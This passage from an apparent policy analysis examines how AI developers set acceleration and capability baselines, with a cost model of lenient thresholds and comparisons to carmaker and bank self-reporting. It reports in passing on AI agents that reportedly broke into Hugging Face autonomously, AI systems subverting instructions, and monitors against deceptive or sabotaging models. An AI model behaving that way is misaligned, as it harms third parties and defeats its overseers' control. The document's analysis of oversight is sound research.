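They leave open which period to use as the baseline, offering 2018–2024, as in Anthropic's older policies, or 2024 alone, as in OpenAI's. The longer period gives a more precise estimate. If progress was already accelerating by 2024, using that year alone gives a higher, and so more lenient, baseline. A baseline can also be too low. Infobae notes METR's caution that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually low, in which case a comparison with those years exaggerates the recent speed-up.

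Fixed baselines, like pre-AI baselines for misuse risk, become less useful once every new result exceeds the trigger. The solution is to keep the baseline and either add higher triggers or have the company report its pace as a multiple of the baseline each time. Resetting "normal" to the new pace would hide the change that the rule was meant to record.

Anthropic's "fastest extended rate" is a baseline that can rise but never fall, unlike a fixed or rolling one. It excludes periods with significant AI contributions, and only this exclusion keeps an AI-driven acceleration from becoming the standard for judging the next one.

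### Which date to use

The formula divides by time, so a later release lowers the measured pace. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that a company could delay a release to stay under the threshold. If the threshold were a factor of 2, a delay of only 40 days would have kept Mythos under it. Opus 4.6 would by then have been more than three months old and would have become the comparison. With the same score, Mythos would have gained 9 points in 101 days, for a ratio of 1.99.

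The delay wouldn't hide the progress permanently. If the next model came out on schedule, the shorter gap would make the rate of progress look higher, so the company would have to keep delaying releases. But a company that keeps its best models for internal use may be delaying releases anyway, for commercial or safety reasons.

By October 2026, Anthropic had three unreleased models whose training had finished between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In the system card for Haiku 5.5, the company estimated an acceleration of 1.7 times. METR's estimate was higher, at 1.9, which Infobae attributes to METR's use of data from unreleased models. The unreleased models make it much harder to argue that progress jumped once, at Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace. Someone who looked only at public models could still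 argue this, according to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

Measuring progress by release dates would also make a cautious company look slow. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He had recommended 60 to 90 days. The company had also paused general releases of new frontier models and postponed the main training of its next one from November to January. The postponed training may slow progress itself, but the pause in releases would lower the measured pace even if it didn't slow research.

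Anterola and colleagues would prefer to use the date a model became available inside the company, but they use release dates because internal dates aren't always public. That is sensible for outside researchers but a poor choice for a law, which can require the company to report the internal date with the score.

### What the index measures

Anterola and colleagues chose the ECI because it covers several years of models and can still measure improvement in the best ones. It will keep doing so while some of its component benchmarks remain difficult, and Epoch can add harder ones. They considered METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete, but by May 2026 too few of its tasks were still beyond frontier models. Earlier work by Epoch found that the slope of the ECI was fairly robust to the choice of benchmarks, although this will need to be checked again each time a benchmark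 is added.

The index's slope can be useful even if the index doesn't capture everything a model can do, as long as the share it misses stays roughly the same each year. That share may not stay the same, because scores also depend on the software around a model and the computation spent on each answer, and newer models make better use of both. If testers give new models little computation, they will underestimate recent progress. Testers will also have to recalculate the baseline if better software raises the scores of old models too.

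Lorica advises caution about METR's estimate, partly because the tasks in the index have clear answers, and models might be improving faster on those than on open-ended work. He also reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and dropped to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. A factor of 2 lies inside that range, so the choice of method could decide whether a company had to report.

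The difference between 1.9 and 1.4 also raises the question of whose progress the law should measure. Anthropic's 2024 wording referred to the world's most capable model. Anterola and colleagues compare each company with its own past, since a company's internal AI would speed up its own research first. An industry-wide figure would be slower to show that one company had pulled ahead. However, a company catching up with its rivals would show rapid growth on its own scale without advancing the field. Reporting both figures would help officials tell the two cases apart.

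Companies also make their own versions of the index. Anthropic's uses a different set of benchmarks from Epoch's, so its scores aren't comparable with the public ones. A ratio largely cancels out differences of scale, as long as the old and new scores come from the same version. If a company computed its baseline on the public index and its current pace on a private one, the ratio would be meaningless, even if both numbers were accurate.

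### Measures other than test scores

Benchmark trends show the result of research but don't show how much of it AI did. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose a wider set of metrics for the extent of automation, its effect on progress, and people's ability to oversee it. They argue that no single metric tracks automation perfectly, so the metrics are most useful together.

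Some measures are records a company could compile fairly easily: the number of researchers, how it divides its compute between uses, and the share of research spending that goes on capital. These help explain why research sped up. If the pace of research doubled while staff numbers and compute followed their old trends, automation would be a more likely explanation than if both had jumped.

Other metrics take more work. A company can ask researchers how they spend their time, or run randomised trials comparing people working with and without AI. It can track how often it uses AI in high-stakes decisions, what permissions its AI systems have, and how often those systems subvert their instructions. The most demanding metric is a retrospective check on whether human reviewers caught the errors that AI introduced. Chan and colleagues would be especially concerned if AI took on more high-stakes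 decisions while the number of defects in its work also rose, and neither change would show up in a trend in capability scores.

Staff surveys are easy to run but need careful interpretation. In informal polls at Anthropic, users of its most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, The Indian Express reports. That was twice the gain staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered these answers very weak evidence, according to Infobae, because staff put little effort into them and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. Taken at face value, the polls would imply that Anthropic had passed a factor of 2 long ago, whereas the benchmark estimate was 1.9. Anthropic tried to remove this confusion between productivity and progress from its policy in April.

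Chan and colleagues want companies to track whether AI is speeding up safety research as much as capabilities research. They suggest that governments set up confidential reporting systems, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. These reports could cover AI's use in high-stakes decisions, incidents of subversion, the distribution of compute and the capital share of spending. Independent groups could estimate headcount and compute from public sources.

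These metrics need baselines too, and some are impossible to reconstruct later. A company can look up its 2024 headcount and can often run old models through a new benchmark, but it can't find out how its researchers divided their time in 2024 if nobody recorded it. A regulator that wants a baseline for measures like this from before heavy automation has to ask for the records early.

### Anthropic's finding in November 2026

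Anthropic spent most of 2026 close to its own threshold. In February it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't crossed the version then in force, but said that ruling this out confidently was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like. In its August risk report, Anthropic put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2", according to Zinner. METR reviewed the full text and calculated a factor of 1.97 from the report's figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by July 15, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view.

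At a factor of 1.97, a baseline 1.5% lower would have produced a doubling. No method described here can measure the ordinary pace of AI research to within 1.5%, so the gap between 1.97 and 2 has no practical meaning. Anthropic accurately stated that the factor was below 2, but readers could learn little from this about how close it was to 2.

The company then changed its account several times in a month, in filings for its planned public share offering. In the first, on October 26, it warned that it might not recognise a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had already happened and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had met the threshold. According to Zinner, it based this claim on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models.

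The day before, Anthropic had published a system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, saying it didn't think the model had met the threshold but calling that assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, because the policy lets the company "observe or expect" a doubling. Others had already concluded that the company had crossed the threshold, including Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom thezvi quotes. She based her view on METR's assessment and Anthropic's policy.

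Counting expected progress helps because any measure of past scores runs late, since the research behind a model took place before its release. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own formula. They point out that a new model can't have helped produce the gain it represents, so the pace is likely to rise further once researchers start using it. A company that waits for a full year of doubled scores may find that the pace of progress is already well over double.

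But forecasts are even harder for outsiders to check than measurements. Zinner notes that Anthropic's filing doesn't specify which future models the company means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when. Anthropic also withheld forecasts for future models from METR's published assessment, along with most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details could help others go faster, and promised a report on where the company stood against its policy, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

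This time, Anthropic relied on its expectations to treat the threshold as met before its measurements required it to. The same wording would have let it wait if it had expected a slowdown.

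## Anticipating what a developer gains from a lenient baseline

Anthropic declared in November that it had met its acceleration threshold, although its own wording of the threshold would have allowed it to wait. Whether regulators can expect other developers to be as candid depends partly on what a developer gains or loses by its choice of baseline. A small model can make these gains and losses explicit.

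### A small model of the choice

Suppose a firm must file a report when a measurement *x* exceeds *k* times a baseline *b*, and the firm picks *b*. Filing costs the firm *C*. If *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100, the expected cost is

*C × (1 − k × b / 100)*

Let *k* be 2 and *C* be $50 million. With a baseline of 20, the trigger is 40, the chance of a report is 60%, and the expected cost is $30 million. With a baseline of 30, the trigger is 60, the chance falls to 40%, and the expected cost is $20 million. The higher baseline saves the firm an expected $10 million without making its product any safer. Each further point added to the baseline saves another $1 million until the baseline reaches 50, when the firm never reports.

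The paperwork costs little. Most of *C* comes from what follows a report, such as stronger safeguards, a delayed release, or questions from officials and customers. Fifty million dollars is a reasonable guess. According to Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Anthropic was reportedly nearing $20 billion in annual revenue in early 2026, or about $55 million a day.

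If leniency were free, the firm would go straight to 50. But an implausible baseline attracts criticism, and presumably more of it the further the firm strays from what outsiders consider normal. Suppose that outsiders would choose 20, and that departing from it costs the firm 0.05 × (*b* − 20)² million dollars. The firm does best where one more point costs as much as it saves:

*0.1 × (b − 20) = C / 50, so b = 20 + C / 5*

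The firm picks 30 when *C* is $50 million. It would pick 40 if *C* were $100 million and 22 if it were $10 million. So a legislature that attaches heavier consequences to reports, to make them matter, also makes firms try harder to avoid them.

Timing matters even more, because a firm that sees *x* before it settles on *b* can choose exactly as much leniency as it needs. If *x* is 58, a baseline of 29 avoids the report, which saves $50 million and costs about $4 million in criticism. Even if *x* is 100, a baseline of 50 costs $45 million, which is still less than the saving. A firm that waits therefore never reports, while one that commits in advance reports 40% of the time. In practice, a baseline chosen at the last minute would look worse and cost more, unless the original wording was so vague that nobody could tell when the firm had chosen it.

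### Fines, ratchets and rivals

California, New York and Illinois fine a large developer that breaks its own framework, so a modest promise is safer than an ambitious one. In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy and admitted that it had finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months, saying that rushed tests were worse. That was a sensible reason, and no law then punished the delay. But if the same promise were now in a framework covered by California's SB 53, missing the deadline by three days could bring a fine of up to $1 million, while a promise to test "regularly" would be almost impossible to break.

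The ratchet effect gives a firm another reason to hold back, because good results now lead to a tougher standard later. The economist Martin Weitzman modelled it in 1980 with a manager who earns a bonus for beating a target, while planners adjust each new target to past output. If they move the target halfway towards the previous year's output, one extra unit of output earns the manager one unit of bonus now but reduces the bonus by half a unit next year, a quarter the year after, and so on. At an interest rate of 10%, the later losses are worth 0.83 units today, so the manager keeps only a sixth of the reward.

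An incident baseline that follows a firm's own record has the same flaw, because the rule becomes stricter as the firm becomes safer. If the trigger is twice the baseline, a firm that cuts its incidents from 20 a month to 10 lowers its trigger from 40 to 20, and a later month with 25 incidents becomes reportable. The firm also has a reason to count incidents generously in the year that sets the baseline, since each extra incident a month raises the later trigger by two.

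Safety practices can ratchet as well. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate industry best practice, so one company's unusually strict baseline may become what officials expect of everyone. That could make companies reluctant to go first. It could also make a strict company welcome a law that binds its rivals. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it noted that the requirements would formalise what it and many other developers already did. It is hard to say how strong the ratchet is among AI developers, because a company that decides against going first leaves no trace.

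Competition raises *C*. Suppose a report costs a developer $50 million if its rivals don't have to report, but only $20 million if they do, because customers then have no better alternative. Raising the baseline from 20 to 30 saves $10 million in the first case and $4 million in the second. If the criticism costs $5 million, as before, the developer gains from raising the baseline only when its rivals aren't reporting. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, made a similar argument about safety commitments in general. As Gallagher reports, he told TIME that the company couldn't make them unilaterally while competitors were "blazing ahead".

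### What makes leniency expensive

In the model, the cost of criticism represents everything that discourages leniency. Reputation is the most obvious part. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, cite research suggesting that developers often respond to public evaluation, particularly when their reputation affects recruitment or relations with regulators. But reputation only discourages choices that outsiders can recognise as lenient, so someone has to know that 20 was the better figure.

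Tort law, under which injured people can sue for compensation, could matter more financially. A court deciding a negligence case asks whether the company took reasonable care, and a company with a more lenient baseline than its rivals would have to defend that choice. If leniency raised the chance of losing a $2 billion case by one percentage point, it would cost the firm an expected $20 million, twice what it saved by moving from 20 to 30. But tort law also gives the company a reason not to file a report, because the report can become evidence that it knew about a danger.

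Other laws apply regardless of what a company has written in its framework. In an August letter about the July break-in at Hugging Face, state attorneys general (2026) told OpenAI that it may have violated consumer-protection and data-privacy statutes. The coalition includes 15 states, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. These are allegations, but they suggest that following a lenient framework would give a company little protection from such laws.

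Employees know things that outsiders don't, including which baseline the engineers first proposed. SB 53 protects employees who report violations of the act, or specific and substantial dangers to the public from catastrophic risk. Anthropic updated its own policy in early 2026 to add reporting channels and let staff ask informally whether something might break its rules. Such provisions were uncommon when Stelling and colleagues studied twelve companies, most of which scored 10% or less for encouraging staff to speak up. An employee who sees the company choose a baseline of 30 rather than 20 may also have no violation to report, since both figures could be defensible.

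Finally, people at these companies may want to know when a model becomes dangerous. If a company uses the same baseline for its legal duties and its own decisions, a lenient baseline hides the danger from its own managers as well. The company can avoid this by keeping two sets of figures, but that creates a record that an employee could disclose or a court could demand.

### How twelve frameworks scored

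The model implies that developers will set loose thresholds when nothing stops them. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI graded the frameworks of twelve companies against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% (Cohere) to 34% (Anthropic), with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54%.

The criteria behind these percentages come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which have had decades to develop their methods, and the study acknowledges that low scores may be natural in a young field. The grades also involve judgement, and they measure what companies promise on paper, which may be more or less than what they do.

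Eight of the twelve companies scored 10% or less for stating thresholds as quantities. They tended to use phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without saying how much uplift is meaningful. None stated how much risk it would tolerate as a combination of probability and severity. In the model's terms, most companies had left *k* or *b* open, so they would choose it after seeing *x*.

An innocent explanation is that nobody yet knows how to put numbers on these risks, and this probably accounts for a good deal. Even the best practices for analysing risk, taken together, scored only 39%, the lowest of the study's four categories. But ignorance explains the governance scores less well. Companies can copy long-established practices such as risk committees and internal audits from banks, and the best governance practices together scored 75%. Yet the median was 20%, and seven companies scored zero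 for involving internal auditors. Stelling and colleagues suggest that governance may be weak because companies haven't adopted existing practices, whereas risk analysis still needs better ones.

Companies further from the frontier also have less to lose by promising a lot, because their models are less likely to reach a threshold. G42, a company in the United Arab Emirates, scored 38% for governance, against 12% for Google DeepMind, 15% for Meta and 16% for xAI. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the top score belonged to a company outside the leading five. The scores fit this explanation only partly. Cohere, Magic and Naver are also outside the leading five but scored poorly, and Anthropic had the highest overall score even though its models come much closer to its thresholds.

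### What Google DeepMind and xAI took out

Two companies replaced their frameworks while the study was under way, so Stelling and colleagues could compare the old text with the new. Google DeepMind's version 3.0 was less specific than version 2.0 in several places:

| Subject | Version 2.0 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Faster AI research | Substantially faster than in 2020–2024, for example twice as fast | Substantially faster than "historical rates" |
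| Cyber capability | Two thresholds, with quantitative benchmarks | One shared threshold |
| Safety case (the argument that a model is safe enough) | The company "will" update it through adversarial testing and revised threat models | The company "may" update it if monitoring makes that necessary |
| Oversight | Three named councils | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Competitors | No provision | The company may consider how much risk it adds relative to them |

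xAI made similar changes between February and August 2025. Where it had written that it "would" do something, it now often wrote "may". It had committed to having outsiders test its safeguards, and dropped that. It had promised to notify law enforcement immediately, and now said that it might.

These edits make a framework harder to break, which is what a company would want if breaking it carried a fine. But both revisions came out before SB 53 took effect in January 2026, although the EU's duties had begun to apply in August 2025 and the California bill was already well advanced. The companies may have been preparing for the law, or they may have found the old wording unworkable. Stelling and colleagues allow for the second possibility and for a third, that the companies changed only the public text and not their internal practice. Neither company published a change log with its reasons,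 so outsiders cannot tell which explanation is right.

xAI's experience with its own numbers may also explain why developers avoid them. Its August framework barred the release of any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a benchmark called MASK. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog group that tracks such promises, says that xAI released a coding model a week later with a score of 71.9%. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. A later model came in at 49%. One result just inside a limit proves nothing, but a company that had decided to aim for the limit would produce the same result.

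A vaguer promise led to a dispute with no clear answer. Google had undertaken to repeat its evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark. Google said this version ran on Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31.1%. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson first said that the older model's evaluations applied, then added that Google had run further safety tests. A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation. Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had been running on Gemini 3.1 Pro all along. If so, Google had compared a new model with itself under an older name. Google has given a different account, and the word "material" is vague enough to fit either one.

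### One document for the law, another for ambition

Anthropic and OpenAI have each kept their ambitious promises in a voluntary document, where they are not enforceable. Just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet the law's requirements and left its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. OpenAI made the same division in May 2026 between its Frontier Governance Framework and the older Preparedness Framework.

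Gallagher calls Anthropic's legal document "significantly thinner" than its voluntary one, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI's legal document is more detailed, but it describes its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for AI self-improvement.

The companies have respectable reasons for the split. OpenAI says its voluntary framework doesn't depend on the legal compute thresholds, may define catastrophe differently, and is meant to exceed legal requirements. If companies could be fined for missing any aspiration they published, they would publish fewer. Still, the split weakens the penalty for breaking one's own framework, and that penalty was supposed to make the companies' best promises binding. A developer can now abandon a promise in its voluntary document and remain in compliance, provided that it doesn't mislead anyone about having done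 so.

### Anthropic makes its thresholds cheaper to cross

The most direct evidence that thresholds create pressure comes from Anthropic, which had set its own. Until February 2026, its policy implied that it would pause development or deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next capability level. In the model, that made *C* enormous. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the policy, said the arrangement had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted in Gallagher). He added that he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure.

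Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the implied promise to pause. Anthropic cited the danger of falling behind less careful rivals. GovAI recounts that the company also said the old policy had given it an incentive not to declare that its models had reached a threshold. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned more demanding measures, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model, into recommendations for the industry.

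How much Anthropic gave up is disputed. A footnote in the old policy let the company lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. GovAI's writers were at first particularly concerned about the loss of the promise to pause, but they were less concerned given this footnote and their existing doubts that Anthropic would ever really pause. They also note that Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards, which it could relax if rivals had none. It now starts with weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

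In the model's terms, the company had lowered *C* instead of raising *b*. If a report costs $10 million rather than $50 million, a move from 20 to 30 saves only $2 million, which no longer covers the $5 million cost of criticism, so the firm settles at 22. Companies should declare more honestly when crossing a threshold costs them less, but a declaration then has fewer consequences. GovAI's writers worry that if a company publishes a finding of unacceptable risk and goes ahead with the release, it won't provoke the public reaction that a pause would have.

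The order of events at Anthropic fits this account. Two weeks before version 3.0, the company determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the lower of its two thresholds for automated research. Crossing it would have obliged the company to write an "affirmative case" that it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own. Version 3.0 dropped the lower threshold and this obligation. It kept the higher threshold, where Anthropic's main commitment was to pursue the relevant goals in its published safety plan. Nine months later, the company announced that it had met the higher threshold.

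This doesn't prove that the lighter consequences made the announcement possible. AI research had also sped up in the meantime, and Anthropic did not use the earlier determination to avoid all the work. It published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 the same day, because it had already promised one for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5.

### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

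On February 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first coding model it treated as having High cyber capability, the lower of the two levels in its Preparedness Framework. Within days, the Midas Project alleged that the release had broken the framework, and therefore SB 53. It argued that a High cyber rating required safeguards in case the model was misaligned and deceived its developers, hid its abilities or sabotaged their research, and that OpenAI had not put the required safeguards in place.

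OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) had anticipated the objection. In a note near the end, OpenAI called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and explained that it had meant to require these safeguards only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that the model had this ability, but it acknowledged that it lacked robust tests for it and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks.

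OpenAI was already monitoring internal use of the model, but only after the fact. The system card acknowledges that such monitoring could not prevent harm well enough to meet the formal standard for internal safeguards. The dispute is therefore almost entirely about whether the standard applied.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53" and that internal experts had confirmed the test results. The article also reports that Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, didn't find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project added that OpenAI's previous, weaker model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously, and that the company should have clarified any unclear rule before the release. An independent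 commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, had described cyber in April 2025 as the only category that triggers safeguards against misalignment. At least one careful reader therefore understood the framework this way long before the dispute, though that doesn't settle what OpenAI intended.

California's Attorney General could have settled the matter, but his office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating. Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in July in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has ...* and reported no official finding.

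OpenAI's reading adds a second condition to the trigger, which can only make the trigger rarer. If 60% of new models reach High in cyber and half of those also have long-range autonomy, the safeguards apply to 30% of models instead of 60%. OpenAI stated this reading on release day, when it already had the test results. The company may well have meant this all along, but a firm that resolves an ambiguity in its own rule after seeing *x* is in the same position as the firm that chooses its baseline last.

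By July, the argument about autonomy was harder to sustain for OpenAI's newer models, because the agents that broke into Hugging Face had reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now that the second condition was clearly met.

### Declaring a danger without proof

The same system card contains one of the best counterexamples to the model of developer incentives. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that GPT-5.3-Codex reached the High threshold for cyber. It applied the rating anyway because GPT-5.3-Codex had passed all three of the company's warning tests, so it couldn't rule out the ability. GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% on the test for breaking into web applications, while the previous model, which OpenAI had not rated High, scored 87%. A company that wanted to avoid the High rating could have cited that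 small difference as a reason not to apply it.

The rating led OpenAI to add a monitoring system that blocked suspicious exchanges, and to require heavy users of the riskiest functions to verify their identity. On deliberately difficult examples, only about a quarter of the model responses that the monitor flagged were high-risk, so it would sometimes block legitimate customers' exchanges. OpenAI was also strict in its biology tests, where it counted a refusal to answer as a success to avoid mistaking a cautious model for an incapable one. But a High rating also advertises a capable product, so it probably burdened the company less than the safeguards suggest.

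OpenAI treated doubt about cyber capability differently from doubt about autonomy in the same document. It could not rule out the cyber capability, so the safeguards applied. On autonomy, it had no evidence of the ability and no robust test for it, so the safeguards did not apply. If OpenAI had used its cyber rule for both, the autonomy condition would probably have been met too, whereas under its autonomy rule the model might never have received a High rating. Because a company can be cautious about one reference point and lenient about another at the same time, it is unwise to judge developers by a single declaration.

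OpenAI's declarations in August placed a greater burden on the company. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that, after early tests of an unreleased model, Astra, the company could not rule out Critical capability, the higher level. OpenAI had concluded this the night before. It paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet new security requirements and extended automatic monitoring to all uses of the model as an agent.

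Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it planned to release next, and was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. The company described "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that monitoring alone added about 20% to the computation being monitored. These actions do not resemble those of a firm that raises *b* whenever it can.

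However, leniency had just become much riskier. OpenAI made the Astra announcement less than a month after the break-in at Hugging Face, and three days after the attorneys general sent their letter. In July, several safety experts had told Nolan that the models involved in the break-in appeared to have already reached the Critical level, at which OpenAI had promised in its framework to "halt further development" until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI didn't answer Fortune's questions on that point. Johnston thought a plain reading of the definition supported the experts, but acknowledged that the models might not meet it, because it requires exploits "of all severity levels" and the ones used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough.

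OpenAI publicly declared that it could not rule out Critical capability for Astra, which had harmed nobody, but it had made no such declaration about the models that had broken into another company. Better evidence about Astra could explain the difference, as could the greater embarrassment of staying silent a second time.

OpenAI has since asked for rules that would also bind its competitors. It argues that voluntary commitments are no longer enough and that safety requirements should take priority over capability growth when the two conflict. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the company also wants a stricter version of SB 53. Concern about safety would explain these requests, but so would competition, since filing a report puts a firm at less of a disadvantage when its rivals must file one too.

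### Learning and self-interest look alike

Companies usually explain revisions to their frameworks by saying that they learned something. Anthropic said this of its 2024 revision, and also admitted faults that a purely self-interested company would have kept quiet about. For example, some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as asking it to reason step by step. Leaving these out lowers *x*, which made a crossing less likely. Anthropic judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began tracking such gaps.

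If learning were the only motive, some revisions should tighten a framework and others loosen it. Anthropic has made both kinds. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could help moderately resourced states develop weapons of mass destruction. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude all sophisticated insiders from its scope, where before it had excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for a state. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports.

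The revisions that tightened the policy mostly concerned distant capabilities or outside oversight, while those that loosened it concerned duties that were about to become burdensome. Anthropic narrowed the security standard in the same month it first applied the standard to a model. It lengthened the testing interval after missing a deadline, and dropped the implied pause as its models approached the next threshold. OpenAI also began rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approached the Critical level, for which it had not yet worked out the safeguards.

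Both self-interest and learning would produce this pattern. A company gains most from loosening a rule just before the rule applies, but it also finds out what a safeguard involves when it tries to build one. According to GovAI, Karnofsky stressed how much effort Anthropic's current protections had taken. A handful of revisions at a few companies is too little evidence to distinguish the two explanations, especially when the public sees the new wording but not the drafts.

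Comparing the date a company proposed a looser baseline with the date it got its test results could reveal more about its motive than its stated reasons do. If it made the proposal before it had the results, it could not have been trying to escape a particular report, though it could have had other motives. If it made the proposal the day after a bad result, its claim to have learned something would need more support. Companies have both dates on file but rarely publish them.

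## Learning from industries where firms supplied their own baselines

Officials and economists have better evidence of how firms choose their baselines from four fields outside AI. Carmakers, banks, large users of electricity and makers of a refrigerant gas all supplied figures that determined how strictly a rule applied to them or how much they received under it.

### Carmakers and the 2021 starting point

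The EU limits the average carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each manufacturer's new cars. In the late 2010s it was replacing one laboratory test, the NEDC, with a more realistic one, the WLTP. Under the European Commission's (2017) rules for the changeover, WLTP averages would count towards compliance from January 2021. The Commission had proposed limits for 2025 and 2030 that were 15% and 30% below a 2021 starting point, which depended on the WLTP values of cars registered in 2020. A manufacturer that reported high WLTP emissions in 2020 would therefore help to make the limits easier to meet for the next decade.

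Carmakers also declared their own CO2 value for each type of car, and an approval authority compared it with the result of a supervised test. Such checks are mainly meant to catch values that are too low, so they did little to deter makers from declaring values that were too high.

In July 2018 the campaign group Transport & Environment published a European Commission paper titled "Risk of inflated starting point for calculating the 2025 and 2030 targets", according to Agence Europe's *'Dieselgate'*. The EU's industry and climate commissioners had sent the paper to the politicians negotiating the new limits, according to Transport & Environment's *European Commission finds evidence of car industry manipulating WLTP tests*.

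The evidence came from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, which had compared declared and measured values in 114 datasets. Declared WLTP values were on average 4.5% above the measured ones, according to *Carmakers accused of inflating WLTP emissions levels*, an article from the BVRLA, a British vehicle-leasing trade body. Under the old test, where a low figure helped a maker meet its current limit, declared values were typically about 4% below the measured ones. A margin for error might explain why makers declared slightly higher values under WLTP, but not why the gap changed direction when the incentive changed.

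The Joint Research Centre also found "some evidence" that carmakers set up their test cars differently for the two tests, to get a high result on the new one and a low result on the old one. They denied any trickery.

Transport & Environment's *Documents reveal* gives an example of the combined effect. A car that should measure 100 grams per kilometre measures 105 because of how the maker prepares it. The maker then declares 4.5% more, about 110. A 15% cut from 100 would bring the car down to 85, but a 15% cut from 110 brings it down to 93.5, only 6.5% below its true emissions.

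Makers also had a reason not to inflate their figures, because many countries tax cars by their CO2 emissions. Transport & Environment's *Ending the CO2 cheating* (2018) infers that the makers must have colluded, since a company that reported high values alone would have lost sales to its rivals. They may have, but each maker could also have read the rule and independently reached the same conclusion.

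In December 2018, before the 2020 figures existed, the European Commission amended its rules through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2018/2042*. The amendment required makers to calculate and report additional WLTP values for cars registered in 2020, so that officials could determine the gap between declared and measured emissions. A 2019 regulation then required national authorities to test cars already on the road against their official values, according to the European Commission. It also required the Commission to monitor real-world emissions with data from fuel meters built into new cars. Outsiders still had trouble checking the result. The ICCT, a research organisation that studies transport emissions, complained in *On the way to “real-world” CO2 values* that public databases did not separate measured values from declared ones.

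### Banks that estimate their own risk

A bank has to fund part of its lending with capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses when borrowers don't repay. Under Basel I, the first international agreement on the subject, regulators sorted loans into broad classes and gave each class a fixed risk weight. Basel II let banks calculate the weights with their own models, using estimates such as the probability that a borrower will default. The lower the estimate, the less capital the bank needs, so a lenient estimate is one that is too low.

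Under Basel II's formula, a bank can reduce the capital it must hold by underestimating a borrower's probability of default. Suppose a bank has a €100 million corporate loan with two and a half years to run, and would lose 45% of it in a default. If the probability of default is 1.5%, the bank needs about €8.4 million of capital. If it puts the probability one percentage point too low, at 0.5%, it needs about €5.6 million, a third less.

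German banks moved their loans to the model-based approach in stages, so loans under the old and new rules existed side by side. *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) studied the change using records of individual loans. A 2015 draft reported that the banks' estimates were 0.5 to 1 percentage point below actual default rates. Loans that banks made under the model-based approach defaulted more often and lost more money, yet had significantly lower risk weights. Interest rates on these loans were also higher, according to an earlier version of the paper, which suggests that the banks recognised the extra risk when they set their prices.

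Defaults above the forecast don't by themselves prove bias, since a recession can cause them even when the forecast was honest. But in the published version, Behn and colleagues found that banks with more to gain underreported risk by more, a pattern bad luck wouldn't produce.

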